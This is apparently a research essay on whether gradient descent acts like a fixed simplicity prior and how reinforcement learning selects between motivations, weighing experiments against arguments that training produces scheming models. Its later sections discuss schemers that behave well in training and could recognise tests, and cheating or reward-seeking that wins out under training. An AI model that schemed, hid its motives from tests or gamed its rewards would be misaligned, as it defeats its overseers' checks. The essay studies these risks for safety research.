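Low rank is a kind of simplicity. Specifying a 100-by-100 matrix generally takes 10,000 numbers, but if its rank is 5, 975 are enough. Evidence that gradient descent lowers the rank instead of a norm is therefore evidence for a simplicity bias, but one that norms describe badly.

The proof also gives a reason for caution in predicting which solution is simplest. Many people would fill the gap in the two-by-two matrix with 0, which gives a matrix that just swaps two numbers. That answer has the shortest description in ordinary language and the smallest nuclear norm, but the highest effective rank of any solution. From half of all starting points, gradient flow moves away from it without limit. A theorist who knew that training favoured simple solutions, but guessed the wrong measure of simplicity, would predict the opposite of what happens.

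The example provides little evidence about fixed priors in general. Any distribution of results on a single data set is consistent with some fixed prior, because we can stop training at a set loss, record how often each solution appears, and call those frequencies the prior. A refutation needs at least two data sets that share solutions. Changing the bottom-right observation from 0 to 0.01 gives a second data set, but no matrix fits both exactly, so the constant-odds property cannot be tested on this pair.

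The prior given by random initialization does fail to match training. Suppose we draw weights from it and keep only the draws that come within 0.01 of each observed entry. If large entries are rare, nearly all the surviving matrices have a negative determinant, because a positive one would need a top-left entry above about 98. Training by gradient flow produces a positive determinant half the time. So in this tiny network, training clearly differs from filtering random draws, the method that the Bayesian-sampling experiments compare it with. Some other fixed prior could still match training.

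The example also doesn't show that the order of learning matters. All three observations are present throughout, and the sign of the determinant is set before training begins. Half the runs go each way, but a fixed prior can allow for such variation between runs. The ReLU neuron depends on the course of training in a stronger sense, because its final weights depend on how far one of them had moved when an example dropped out, though every run that starts from zero gives the same answer.

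The table sets out which claims each result affects:

| Result | Training minimises a norm | One exact formula covers all data sets | Training draws from a fixed prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Razin and Cohen | Fails for every norm on one data set | Open, and effective rank fits the example | Fails for random starting weights, open for others |
| Li and colleagues | Fails for the nuclear norm | Open, with a greedy procedure as the replacement | Untested |
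| Vardi and Shamir | Fails exactly, but ℓ2 is right within a factor of 2 | Fails for one neuron | Fails for one neuron |
| Dauber and colleagues | Fails on constructed problems | Fails on constructed problems | Untested |
| Das and colleagues | Untested | Untested | Untested, and each starting scale could have its own prior |

### Whether alignment arguments needed a norm

None of the alignment arguments relies on a norm. Hubinger compares description lengths, and Carlsmith's counting arguments do not measure the size of solutions. The two-by-two matrix example therefore gives no reason to reject any of them, though it should make anyone who relies on simplicity less confident about which measure of simplicity applies.

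That loss of confidence could matter a good deal, because Hubinger's case depends on the schemer's goal having a short description and on its extra reasoning incurring little penalty. If Jacot's approach describes real training, the relevant measure would be circuit size, and each extra step of reasoning would need its own gates. The advantage of a short goal would then have to outweigh the penalty for those gates. If training instead favours something like low rank, nobody knows how to compare a schemer with an honest model, because no one has defined what rank means for a motivation.

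Vardi and Shamir's result is the most direct challenge to Hubinger, whose calculation depends on a fixed prior. In their example, two solutions both fit the data perfectly, and changing the data reverses which one training reaches. But these solutions differ by less than 0.2 in one weight and behave almost identically, whereas an honest model and a schemer behave very differently in some situations outside training. To undermine Hubinger's calculation, the data would have to shift the odds between solutions that different, in the kinds of networks developers actually train.

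## Whether trained networks look like draws from a fixed prior

If training draws from a fixed prior, training the same network many times on the same data should produce each solution about as often as the prior predicts. Researchers have tested this for one natural candidate, the prior that comes from setting the weights at random. They have also measured how much trained networks differ, which is easier but reveals less about the prior.

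### Counting what gradient descent finds

Mingard and colleagues trained a network a million times to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. Each run used the same 10,000 images and stopped as soon as the network classified all of them correctly. They then recorded the network's answers on 100 other images and treated each string of 100 answers as a function. The network could have produced any of about 10^30 such strings while still fitting the training images.

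For comparison, the researchers needed networks with random weights that also fit all 10,000 images. Finding these by drawing weights at random was infeasible, so they drew a million samples from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that matches randomly weighted networks exactly in the limit of infinite width.

The same few tens of functions made up 90 per cent of the results under either method, and their frequencies usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The functions that both methods found accounted for 97.7 per cent of the SGD runs and 99.96 per cent of the Gaussian process samples. The match was looser but still good for networks that classified clothing or film reviews, and for several other optimisers. Mingard and colleagues concluded that most of the training bias is present before training starts, and that the optimiser makes smaller differences. For example, increasing the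 batch size from 32 to 512 raised the average test error with one optimiser from 1.13 to 2.67 per cent.

A factor of ten, or about 3.3 bits in Hubinger's terms, is small compared with the many orders of magnitude that separate these functions from the average one. It would hardly matter if aligned models started with a 10,000-bit disadvantage, but it could reverse the prediction if the disadvantage were only three bits.

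The match also depends on how strongly the prior favours a few functions. When Mingard and colleagues randomised 20 per cent of the training labels, the functions that both methods found still accounted for 99.3 per cent of the Gaussian process samples, but only 24.3 per cent of the trained networks. Average test error was 13.4 per cent for the trained networks and 5.8 per cent for the samples. They suggest that when one function occupies a vastly larger region of weight space than the others, gradient descent will probably end up there whatever route it takes. When the regions are closer in size, the details of the optimiser matter more.

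Mingard, Rees and colleagues went further in their Occam's razor study (2025) by changing the prior. Drawing the initial weights from a wider distribution made random networks much less biased towards simple functions. They combined each prior with an estimate of how well functions of different complexity fit the data, and accurately predicted the complexity of the functions SGD learned. This is better evidence than a correlation under one prior, though changing the scale of the initial weights also changes how gradient descent moves.

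### Guessing the weights

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues tested whether networks could generalise without gradient descent. They drew every weight of a small image classifier at random between −1 and 1, and redrew them all until the classifier labelled every training image correctly. The classifier had more than 10,000 weights, but the training sets had only 2 to 32 images from two classes. Larger sets would have taken too long, since a network that guessed labels at random would get all 32 right only about once in four billion attempts.

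The same architecture, with different weights, could fit the training images and misclassify all 10,000 test images. Chiang and colleagues guessed weights until they found networks that fit the training images, and these did about as well on the test images as networks they trained with SGD. They proposed the volume hypothesis, that good solutions occupy much more of weight space than bad ones. However, they compared only networks with similar training loss, after rescaling the weights, and noted that SGD did much better without that restriction.

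Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced the match between SGD and guessing to an unusual choice of starting weights. They produced 2,000 networks with each method, using 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. When SGD started from weights between −1 and 1, its networks averaged 83.6 per cent accuracy on the test images, against 82.8 per cent for guessing. Weights this large make a network's outputs extreme, so once the network classifies the training images correctly, the loss is almost zero, leaving little gradient to improve it. With standard, smaller starting weights, SGD reached 96.3 per cent. Guessing did not improve, because multiplying all of a layer's weights by the same positive number doesn't change which class gets the highest score.

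SGD therefore found networks that were rare among random networks that fit the data. Widening the network improved the results of SGD but not of guessing, while adding layers made both worse. Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture.

These results are evidence against the prior given by random weights, but SGD might still draw from another fixed prior. Peleg and Hein think SGD does better because it finds networks with wider margins, which makes another fixed prior less likely. For linear classifiers, a bias toward wide margins rules out a fixed prior, because which classifier has the widest margin depends on the training data.

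The two comparisons may disagree partly because they used very different amounts of data. Mingard and colleagues found that SGD matched random sampling more closely as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images, while Peleg and Hein used 16 images. A language model trains on a huge amount of text, but perhaps only a little of it affects which motivation the model acquires, so it is unclear which experiment is the better guide to language models.

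The architecture also matters when weights are guessed at random. *Neural Redshift* (2024) reports that Chiang and colleagues' result holds with a different loss function, but not with an architecture built to have no preference for simple functions. Random weights generalise only if the architecture turns most of them into simple functions.

### Random draws in larger networks

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved that random draws can generalise in networks far too large for anyone to sample. They consider a learner that chooses uniformly among all the weights, within some range, that fit n training examples. Suppose the network has width W and depth D, and a smaller one of width w and depth d could explain the data. With high probability, the learner's error rate on new inputs is then at most about

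w × d × W × D / n,

ignoring constants and logarithms. If a network 5 units wide and 2 layers deep explains the data, and the learner uses one 100 units wide and 10 layers deep, the numerator is 10,000. The larger network has more than 90,000 weights, so the bound is much better than one would expect from its size alone.

The reason is similar to Bushnaq's counting argument for a simplicity prior. The small network fits inside the large one in a huge number of ways, because many of the remaining weights can vary without changing the output. Since weights are continuous, the small network must also keep working when its own weights change slightly.

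The theorem means that a network's success on new data is not evidence that gradient descent adds its own bias. It is also not evidence of a fixed prior, since SGD can generalise without drawing from one. The error rate weights inputs by how often they occur in training, so a model that misbehaved on one input in a billion would have an almost perfect score.

Random draws can also work in language models if they are taken near the pretrained weights. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, created thousands of versions of a model by adding random noise to its weights, kept the 50 that scored best on a small training set, and combined their answers by vote. With models of up to 8 billion parameters, this mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning methods on mathematics, coding, writing and chemistry, for the same amount of training computation. The comparison somewhat favours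 the random draws, because it combined answers from 50 versions, while the models trained by reinforcement learning typically answered once. Some of the gains also came from better-formatted answers.

Gan and Isola found that the share of random changes that improve a model rises with its size. They compared the scores reached by guessing and by reinforcement learning, but did not check whether the two methods reach the same solutions. Their result therefore suggests but does not show that the last stage of training resembles a draw from a distribution centred on the pretrained weights. The changes that helped most on one task tended to hurt performance on others, so models can do equally well on the task used to select them and behave quite differently elsewhere.

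### Runs that agree on the training task

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) showed how large such differences can be in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. All the runs used the same pretrained weights and training examples, and differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small output layer. On new examples similar to the training examples, all 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent.

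The researchers then tested the models on sentence pairs that would mislead a model that relied on shared words. For instance, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". The models' accuracy on pairs of this kind ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent. The training data did not determine how to handle these pairs, and small random differences were enough to change what the models did.

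Variation between runs is compatible with a fixed prior, although this result is often cited as evidence of path dependence. The experiment does show that the bias is not always strong enough to make every run learn the same rule.

Repeated pretraining has given more uniform results. In a comment on *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, one reader suggested comparing five runs each of two small language models that Stanford researchers had released. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The random seed determined the initial weights and the order of the data. Task performance, the linguistic information inside the models and the timing of the phases of training were highly consistent across runs, apart from a few outliers.

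The same reader of the post described a similar regularity in induction heads, the parts of a language model that help it continue repeated sequences. They form suddenly, at around the same point in training, across a range of model sizes and architectures. These findings are consistent with the BERT experiment, where the models also looked alike on ordinary tests. Testing whether different pretraining runs produce different rules requires inputs on which those rules give different answers.

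Another reader pointed to reinforcement learning, where different seeds often give quite different results. A third cited "ossification", an effect from research on transfer between tasks. If there is enough code to train on, a small model pretrained on text can end up worse at programming than one trained from scratch. This suggests that early training can have lasting effects, but the two models have seen different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order. A better test would give both models the same text and code in different orders.

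Grokking is the main example of early differences disappearing. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analysed the workings of a small network that had learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. The network represented each number as a rotation and combined the rotations, as when adding hours on a clock face. During training, it first memorised the training answers. The rotation mechanism then grew gradually, and weight decay later removed the memorised answers.

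Every run that groks completely computes the same function, because each pair of numbers has only one right answer, but the mechanisms vary. Different runs use different rotation speeds, and Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that modest changes to the setup can lead a network to a different algorithm. Grokking shows that late training can erase an early solution, but it cannot show that every run would converge on the same motivation, since several motivations could earn a perfect score.

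### How a fixed prior can produce stages

Sudden changes during training do not necessarily show that one must follow the process step by step. Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, explains why. It describes Bayesian learning in models where many different weights compute the same function, as in neural networks. The prior over weights is fixed, and weights lose probability gradually as their loss adds up over more examples, rather than being eliminated for any error.

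For a region of weights around one solution, the theory compares solutions by their free energy, which for large n is approximately

F = nL + λ ln n,

where n is the number of examples, L is the average loss and λ is the local learning coefficient. This coefficient measures complexity. It is low when one can change the weights in many ways without raising the loss much. The region's probability is proportional to e^(−F), so the solution with the lowest free energy dominates.

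Suppose a complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one, but its λ is higher by 5 (invented figures). After 1,000 examples, its better fit lowers its free energy by 10 and its complexity raises it by about 34.5, so the simple solution is favoured by roughly 45 billion to one. After 10,000 examples, the better fit lowers it by 100 and the complexity raises it by about 46, so the complex solution is favoured by more than 10^23 to one. The posterior switches abruptly from the simple solution to the complex one at about 4,200 examples, even though the prior never changes.

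Staged learning alone therefore does not refute a fixed prior. A Bayesian posterior depends on the data but not on the order in which they arrive, so a direct test of path dependence would train networks on the same examples in different orders.

Trained networks may not follow the posterior. *You Are What You Eat* hypothesizes that SGD at a given step resembles the posterior after some number of examples, and that this number grows as training continues. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to reinforcement learning and tests one of its predictions. It replaces loss with regret, the difference between the reward an agent gets on average and the most it could get. The theory predicts that agents will move in stages from simple behaviour with high regret to complex behaviour with low regret.

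The agent was a mouse in an 11-by-11 grid that earned a larger reward the sooner it reached a piece of cheese. In the main setting, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40 per cent of episodes and in a random place in the rest. The agent usually went through three stages. It first moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. Then it headed for the corner, passing through the cheese if it lay on the way. Finally it went straight to the cheese. Over 25 runs, the average estimate of λ was about 30 in the first stage, 126 in the second and 328 in the third, and regret fell sharply at each transition.

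The results agree well with the prediction, but the test is lenient. The researchers chose this setting because it produced the most runs with both transitions, and the prediction covers only the direction of change. Greedy low-rank learning also produces stages of increasing complexity, without any Bayesian posterior. The theorem requires that the best agents almost always get the highest possible reward. Elliott and colleagues say the exact relation between the posterior and SGD is an open problem.

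The experiment also gives a small example of variation between seeds. The researchers tried 12 combinations of settings, with about 25 runs of each. In one combination, some runs went through the corner-seeking stage before reaching the best policy, while others went directly to it. If training had stopped early, some of the agents would have been heading for the corner.

### Which experiments test constant odds

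Testing the constant-odds property takes two training sets that the same solutions fit, but most of the experiments here keep the data fixed:

| Study | What the researchers varied | What the result tests |
|---|---|---|
| Mingard and colleagues, main experiment | SGD or random sampling | Whether SGD matches the random-weights prior |
| Mingard and colleagues, other training sets | Number of images, share of random labels | Whether that match holds on other data, an indirect test of constant odds |
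| Chiang and colleagues, Peleg and Hein | SGD or guessing, starting weights, network size | Whether the two methods generalise equally well |
| McCoy and colleagues, *PolyPythias* | Random seed | Similarity between runs |
| Grokking studies | Training time, seed, setup | Whether early solutions last, and similarity between runs |
| Elliott and colleagues | Seed, cheese position, discounting of later rewards | Order of the stages |

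The second row is only an indirect test because Mingard and colleagues define a function by its 100 answers on the test set. Each string of answers covers an enormous number of complete functions, which differ on images outside the test set. Constant odds apply to complete functions, but the odds between two groups of them can change under a fixed prior if new data eliminate more of one group than of the other.

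Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) come closer to a direct test in *Sometimes I am a Tree*. They trained small language models to turn some statements into questions and copy others unchanged. The correct rule for forming a question is to move the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, so "the walrus that can sing does giggle" becomes "does the walrus that can sing giggle?" A model could instead learn to move whichever auxiliary verb comes first, which here is "can". The training questions fit both rules, and the copied statements did not favour either. Yet models tended to learn the correct rule when the copied statements had clauses embedded in the middle, like the one about the walrus, and the other rule when those statements were simpler. With data between these two cases, the result varied from seed to seed.

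The odds between the two rules clearly changed with data that both rules fit. But each rule describes a group of functions, so a fixed prior could still explain the change. Suppose there are four possible models, with these invented prior probabilities:

| | Copies only simple statements | Copies all statements | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the first auxiliary | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Moves the main auxiliary | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

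If the training data contain only simple statements, all four models fit, and the odds favour the first rule by 9 to 4. Adding complex statements eliminates both models in the first column, which leaves odds of 2 to 1 in favour of the second rule. The odds between the groups change even though the relative odds of the two surviving models stay the same throughout.

The same thing could happen with motivations. Harder tasks could change the odds between schemers and honest models just by eliminating the less capable members of each group, even with a fixed prior and no path dependence. Hubinger's calculation avoids this problem by assuming that all the candidates already understand the world equally well and behave perfectly in training, so it doesn't cover earlier stages of training.

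In singular learning theory, if two solutions have the same loss and their λ differs by 5, the odds in favour of the simpler one grow in proportion to n^5, so ten times as much data multiplies them by 100,000. Weights close to a solution usually fit the data slightly less well, and the penalty for this grows with the amount of data. A complex solution tolerates fewer changes to its weights, so it loses more of the region around it. A fixed prior therefore gives constant odds only if fitting the data is all or nothing.

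A cleaner experiment would compare the odds between pairs of complete functions on a task with few enough inputs to list, such as all seven-bit strings. The Occam's razor study used networks on inputs of this size, but it compared distributions over complexity and error rather than the odds between pairs of functions. Vardi and Shamir's proof for a single ReLU neuron gives the clearest violation so far of constant odds between individual solutions.

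### From digit classifiers to motivations

The experiments that most support a fixed prior cannot distinguish a schemer from an honest model. Mingard and colleagues treat two networks as the same function if they agree on 100 ordinary test images, and a schemer would act like an honest model on ordinary inputs. Telling them apart would require situations in which they act differently. McCoy and colleagues used such situations to tell apart rules about sentences, but this is harder for scheming, because a capable schemer might recognise the test and behave honestly.

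We also don't know how strongly the prior favours one motivation over another. SGD matched random sampling well on clean images, where a few functions dominated, and badly when a fifth of the labels were random. Predicting text differs from both cases because the same words can have many reasonable continuations and no model reaches zero error. Developers then train the model further by reinforcement learning, where its own behaviour affects the training data. None of the digit experiments include that step.

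The evidence on the other side is also limited. McCoy and colleagues showed that the same data can lead to different rules about word order, but a motivation might affect a model's score more, or emerge more gradually, than such a rule. Their result is enough to reject a general claim that training always determines how a network generalises, but not to estimate how much motivations vary.

Repeating the experiments at full scale would be extremely expensive. Mingard and colleagues could do a million runs because each network was tiny, while *PolyPythias* has only ten runs per model size. If training produced a particular motivation once in every hundred runs, ten runs would miss it about 90 per cent of the time.

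## Whether early behaviour decides which motivation reinforcement learning selects

In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own training examples. It attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. An approach that the model never tries gets no reinforcement, even if it would have scored well. Early behaviour can therefore affect the outcome, and experiments on a fixed set of images cannot detect this effect. How much early behaviour matters depends on whether the competing approaches earn exactly the same reward, as Hubinger assumes schemers and aligned models do, or slightly different rewards.

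### Why the likelier of two equal options gains

In a 2026 post, the AI safety group Geodesic studies a very simple learner that chooses among a few options. Each option i has a parameter θᵢ, and the learner picks it with probability

pᵢ = e^θᵢ / Z,

where Z is the sum of the exponentials of all the parameters. This rule is called a softmax. If option i earns reward rᵢ, the average reward R is the sum of pᵢrᵢ over all the options.

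Raising θᵢ by a tiny amount ε raises pᵢ by εpᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and lowers every other probability pⱼ by εpᵢpⱼ. Adding up the effects on reward, R changes by εpᵢ(rᵢ − R). Gradient ascent, which moves each parameter in proportion to its effect on R, therefore changes θᵢ at the rate

pᵢ(rᵢ − R).

The difference rᵢ − R is the option's advantage over the average. The factor pᵢ appears because the learner gets feedback on an option only when it picks that option.

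Suppose two options both earn the highest reward, r. The odds of option 1 over option 2 are e^(θ₁ − θ₂), and θ₁ − θ₂ changes at the rate (p₁ − p₂)(r − R). The factor r − R is positive as long as the learner sometimes does worse than r. If option 1 starts out likelier, p₁ − p₂ is positive too, so the odds in its favour keep growing, which Geodesic calls a rich-get-richer dynamic.

For example, suppose a model fails a task 90 per cent of the time, succeeds with an aligned motivation 6 per cent of the time and succeeds with a misaligned one 4 per cent of the time. Success earns a reward of 1 with either motivation and failure earns 0, so the average reward is 0.1. The parameter for the aligned motivation rises at a rate of 0.06 × 0.9 = 0.054 and the one for the misaligned motivation at 0.04 × 0.9 = 0.036, while the parameter for failing falls at 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

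One can work out the later stages without simulating the steps, because two quantities stay constant. The first is the sum of the parameters, since the three rates add up to zero. The second is the difference between the inverse exponentials e^(−θᵢ) of any two options with the same reward. Each inverse exponential changes at the rate −(rᵢ − R)/Z, which is the same for both options. Here the difference is 1/0.04 − 1/0.06, or about 8.3. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) is the source of this second quantity and also gave the first proof that the more likely option gains.

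These two facts determine the split at any given failure rate. The last column shows what would happen if successes stayed divided 60 to 40:

| Failing | Aligned and misaligned, gradient ascent | Aligned and misaligned, constant odds |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6% and 4% | 6% and 4% |
| 50% | 35% and 15% | 30% and 20% |
| 10% | 73% and 17% | 54% and 36% |
| 1% | 91% and 8% | 59% and 40% |

The odds grow from 3:2 to about 12:1, although the grader never distinguishes the two motivations. If the starting figures for aligned and misaligned success were swapped, the misaligned motivation would end up at 91 per cent.

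The aligned motivation's lead also depends on how hard the task is. If the model started with the same 60 to 40 split but succeeded only 1 per cent of the time, the aligned motivation would lead by about 96 to 3 when failures were down to 1 per cent. If the model started out succeeding 90 per cent of the time, the lead would be only 70 to 29, because the head start has less time to compound on an easier task. So two tasks on which both motivations always succeed can produce very different odds between the motivations, which the constant-odds property rules out.

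Barzdukas and colleagues left open whether the less likely of two equally rewarded options eventually disappears. In this example, the misaligned option's share does shrink towards zero, though slowly. The exponential of the misaligned parameter can never exceed 1/8.3, or 0.12. The parameter for failing falls without limit and the three parameters have a constant sum, so the aligned parameter must rise without limit. When the misaligned share is down to 1 per cent, the model is failing only about once in 8,000 attempts.

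### How much depends on the update rule

Treating the starting policy as a fixed prior over attempts and discarding failures would give the last column of the table. A fixed prior normally describes how many finished models have each motivation, whereas the percentages here describe how often one model acts on each. Reinforcement learning can also produce that column if it uses natural gradient ascent, which adjusts each step for how much it changes the probabilities. Barzdukas and colleagues point out that this method removes the factor pᵢ. Each parameter then rises at a rate equal to its reward, up to a shift common to all of them, so equally rewarded options keep exactly the same odds relative to each other as they had at the start. Biologists call this process replicator dynamics, where each type in a population grows in proportion to its fitness advantage.

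Other common choices in training would also weaken the effect. Adam divides each parameter's step by the size of its recent gradients. In a noise-free version of the example, it would raise the aligned and misaligned parameters at nearly the same speed, which would roughly preserve the odds. Developers also often penalise a model for moving away from its starting behaviour. With the usual penalty of strength β, the best policy gives each option a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(rᵢ/β), where rᵢ is the option's reward. Two options with equal rewards would then return to their starting odds of 60 to 40 if training continued long enough.

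With the same starting policy and the same rewards, one update rule can preserve the odds while another multiplies them by eight. A language model doesn't have a separate parameter for each motivation, so changing its weights to favour one approach may affect the others. Geodesic says it has not studied other ways of parameterising the policy.

### Luck in the first successes

The calculation so far uses the exact gradient, but real training estimates it from a limited number of attempts. Geodesic simulates a standard method that compares each attempt's reward with the average for its group. Suppose aligned and misaligned success both start at 5 per cent, and the learner makes four attempts per update. About two thirds of the time, all four fail and the learner doesn't change. The first success is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned, and the update makes that kind of success more likely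 on later attempts.

Geodesic's simulated runs from such a balanced start ended with quite different mixtures. The mixtures varied less with larger groups and smaller steps, which follow the exact gradient more closely. This is path dependence in a stronger sense than variation between random draws, because early chance differences change which attempts the model learns from next.

Geodesic also lets each motivation produce a range of actions, some of them unsuccessful. The aligned and misaligned motivations lead to the same actions in training but to different ones elsewhere. The same equations apply if each motivation is given the average reward of its actions. The simulated models looked alike in training whatever their initial mixture of motivations, so a developer watching the success rate would have had no warning of how they would differ elsewhere. Outside training, only the model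 that started out mostly aligned behaved well.

### When one option earns more

Geodesic then considers a model that can do a task faithfully or cheat. Faithful work succeeds 80 per cent of the time, so it earns an average reward of 0.8, while cheating always earns 1. Suppose the model starts by working faithfully 9 per cent of the time, cheating 1 per cent and failing the rest. The parameter for faithful work rises at about 0.065, seven times as fast as the one for cheating, because the model tries faithful work much more often.

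This lead is temporary and can only delay cheating. Once the model works faithfully 99 per cent of the time and cheats 1 per cent, its average reward is 0.802, slightly more than faithful work earns. The parameter for faithful work therefore starts to fall, while the one for cheating keeps rising. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that under the exact gradient, the probability of any option with less than the highest reward tends to zero.

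The delay can be long, however. With only these two options left, the probability of cheating, p, grows at the rate 0.4p²(1 − p)². It takes about 270 time units to reach 50 per cent if it starts at 1 per cent, and about 2,530 if it starts at 0.1 per cent, more than nine times as long. Under replicator dynamics, the lower starting point would make it take only about 1.5 times as long. A developer who made cheating ten times rarer before reinforcement learning might therefore prevent it for a whole training run, or might gain very little.

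Sampling makes the delay less reliable. In Geodesic's simulations, training with the exact gradient led to faithful work from some starting points, but some sampled runs from those same points led to cheating because the model happened to cheat early and was rewarded for it.

A small difference in reward could also favour aligned models. Geodesic suggests that a scheming motivation might explain good behaviour slightly less well than an honest one, because a schemer will sometimes defect. Training might then shift towards honesty even if scheming was much more common at the start. In the two-option case, the time this takes is inversely proportional to the difference in reward, so an advantage of 0.001 needs 200 times as long as one of 0.2. A perfect schemer, which never defects in training and loses no reward through its extra reasoning, would have no such disadvantage.

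### Selecting between policies in language models

Barzdukas and colleagues tested whether language models follow these dynamics. They fine-tuned a small model, Gemma 3 1B, on answers from two invented characters. Alice answered science questions labelled "Distribution: A" correctly and refused those labelled "Distribution: B". Bob did the reverse. The questions were the same under both labels, and each answer began with the character's name. The fine-tuned model answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half.

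They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, rewarding only correct answers. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 per cent on A questions and fell from 40 per cent to zero on B questions, even though the questions were the same apart from the label. When they trained it on B questions instead, it came to answer as Bob. In a model with 27 billion parameters, accuracy likewise rose from 46 to 92 per cent on A questions and fell from 44 per cent to zero on B questions.

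The effect did not depend on the names. In another version, the model reasoned in English when it was going to answer A questions and refuse B questions, and in Chinese when it was going to do the opposite. The researchers rewarded correct answers to B questions, whichever language the model reasoned in. The share of Chinese reasoning on A questions rose from 40 to 95 per cent, and accuracy on those questions fell from 55 to 11 per cent.

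In all these experiments, the policies earn different rewards. Bob refuses A questions and scores nothing on them, so any method that reinforces success would favour Alice. In a version with 20 policies, one had a similar advantage because only it answered all three kinds of question used in training. The results show that reinforcement learning can select between existing patterns of behaviour, and that this also brings in parts of the selected pattern that weren't trained directly, but they don't show what happens when two patterns score the same.

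An experiment with dates comes closer to answering this question. Its fine-tuning examples came from three policies, which answered questions labelled with years up to a cutoff and refused later ones. The policy with a 2024 cutoff supplied 80 per cent of the examples, the 2025 policy 15 per cent and the 2026 policy 5 per cent. The 2025 and 2026 policies both answered 2025 questions correctly, so reinforcement learning on those questions rewarded them equally. After that training, the model followed the 2025 policy 81 per cent of the time. If the odds between these two policies had stayed at 15 to 5, it could have followed the 2025 policy at most 75 per cent of the time.

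This is weak evidence that the more likely policy gained. The fine-tuned model did not reproduce the intended mixture exactly, so the odds may not have been 15 to 5 when reinforcement learning began. The paper's appendix also describes counting policy names in answers generated by always taking the most probable next word, which exaggerates the lead of whichever policy is ahead.

The next stage gives clearer evidence about differences in reward. When the researchers trained the same model on 2026 questions, which the 2025 policy refused, the 2026 policy rose to 96 per cent, even though the 2025 policy had been ahead after the previous stage. The mouse in the experiment by Elliott and colleagues also stopped heading for the corner once it learned the more rewarding direct route to the cheese. In both cases, training could find an alternative that earned more reward. Accuracy on 2027 questions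 stayed at zero throughout, because none of the three policies answered them.

Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately built the policies into their models and do not expect natural failures to look much like them. A real model's motivations may be less distinct, and training may change them rather than only select among them.

### Traits that spread along with success

One can also follow a trait without dividing the model into separate policies. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive the change in a trait's average level over one training step as

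ΔT = Cov(ω, s).

Here s measures how strongly an output shows the trait, and ω is the output's probability after the step divided by its probability before. Their covariance, Cov, is positive if outputs with more of the trait tend to become more probable. Biologists use the same relation, the Price equation, to describe natural selection.

The equation explains why misaligned success in the earlier example rises from 4 per cent to a little over 18 per cent before it falls. At first it is a much larger share of successful attempts than of all attempts, so it becomes more common as the model learns to succeed. It declines later, when most attempts succeed and its main competitor is aligned success.

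Soubki and colleagues ran a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions per prompt, and rewarded only the quality of the action. A trait that tended to accompany good actions became more common, one that tended to accompany poor actions became rarer, and one that no action displayed could not change. They also trained a small language model on arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, which was right between 10 and 90 per cent of the time, depending on the run. They rewarded only correct answers and measured how far a wrong suggestion swayed the model. Estimates from the equation closely followed the measured change.

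That agreement checks the measurements more than it shows a successful forecast, because calculating ω requires the model from after the step. The equation holds by definition under any update rule. With gradient ascent, ω is larger for the more likely of two equally rewarded options, while with replicator dynamics it is the same for both. The equation alone therefore can't be used to determine whether an early lead grows. It does explain why a motivation has to appear in some attempts before reinforcement learning can select it.

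### Whether varied training outweighs the start

If a starting model almost never reasons about reward, the rich-get-richer dynamic suggests that reward-seeking should stay rare. *Physics of RL*, a 2026 post, argues that training on enough different tasks can overcome this. But training may not produce a reward-seeker at all. In the extreme case, a model could memorise a good action for every training task without any concept of reward.

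In the post's mathematical model, each attempt at a task either involves reward-seeking or relies on a skill specific to that task. Both approaches improve in proportion to how often the AI uses them, and both can eventually reach a perfect score. Progress on one task also carries over to similar tasks, both for the task-specific skills and for the habit of reward-seeking and skill at it.

When a model trains on a single task, reward-seeking can become dominant if it scores better at the start and the task-specific skill improves too slowly to catch up. It can also become dominant without a better start if it improves much faster. Training on more tasks strengthens whatever carries over between them. If thinking about the grader helps on average, and skill at this carries over between tasks at least as well as the task-specific skills do, enough tasks will make reward-seeking dominant even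 if it was very rare at first.

The post finds that plotting the number of tasks needed against the initial probability of reward-seeking on log-log axes gives a nearly straight line. Each tenfold cut in the initial probability therefore multiplies the number of tasks needed by about the same factor. If that factor were 3 (an invented figure), making reward-seeking a thousand times rarer at the start would multiply the number of tasks needed by 27.

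Both approaches can reach a perfect score, so they end in a tie. A temporary difference in reward while the model is still learning decides between them. Hubinger's simplicity argument would miss this difference because it compares only the finished models. A tie at the end of training is therefore no evidence that two motivations earned equal rewards during training.

The conclusion depends on which alternatives the model includes. It compares reward-seeking with narrow skills, but a general habit of working out what the user wants could carry over between tasks just as well. A commenter similarly noted that arithmetic probably generalises well too and is not reward-seeking. If the helpful habit does carry over, varied training would favour broad motivations over narrow ones, but it would favour reward-seeking over honest helpfulness only if thinking about the grader also scored better.

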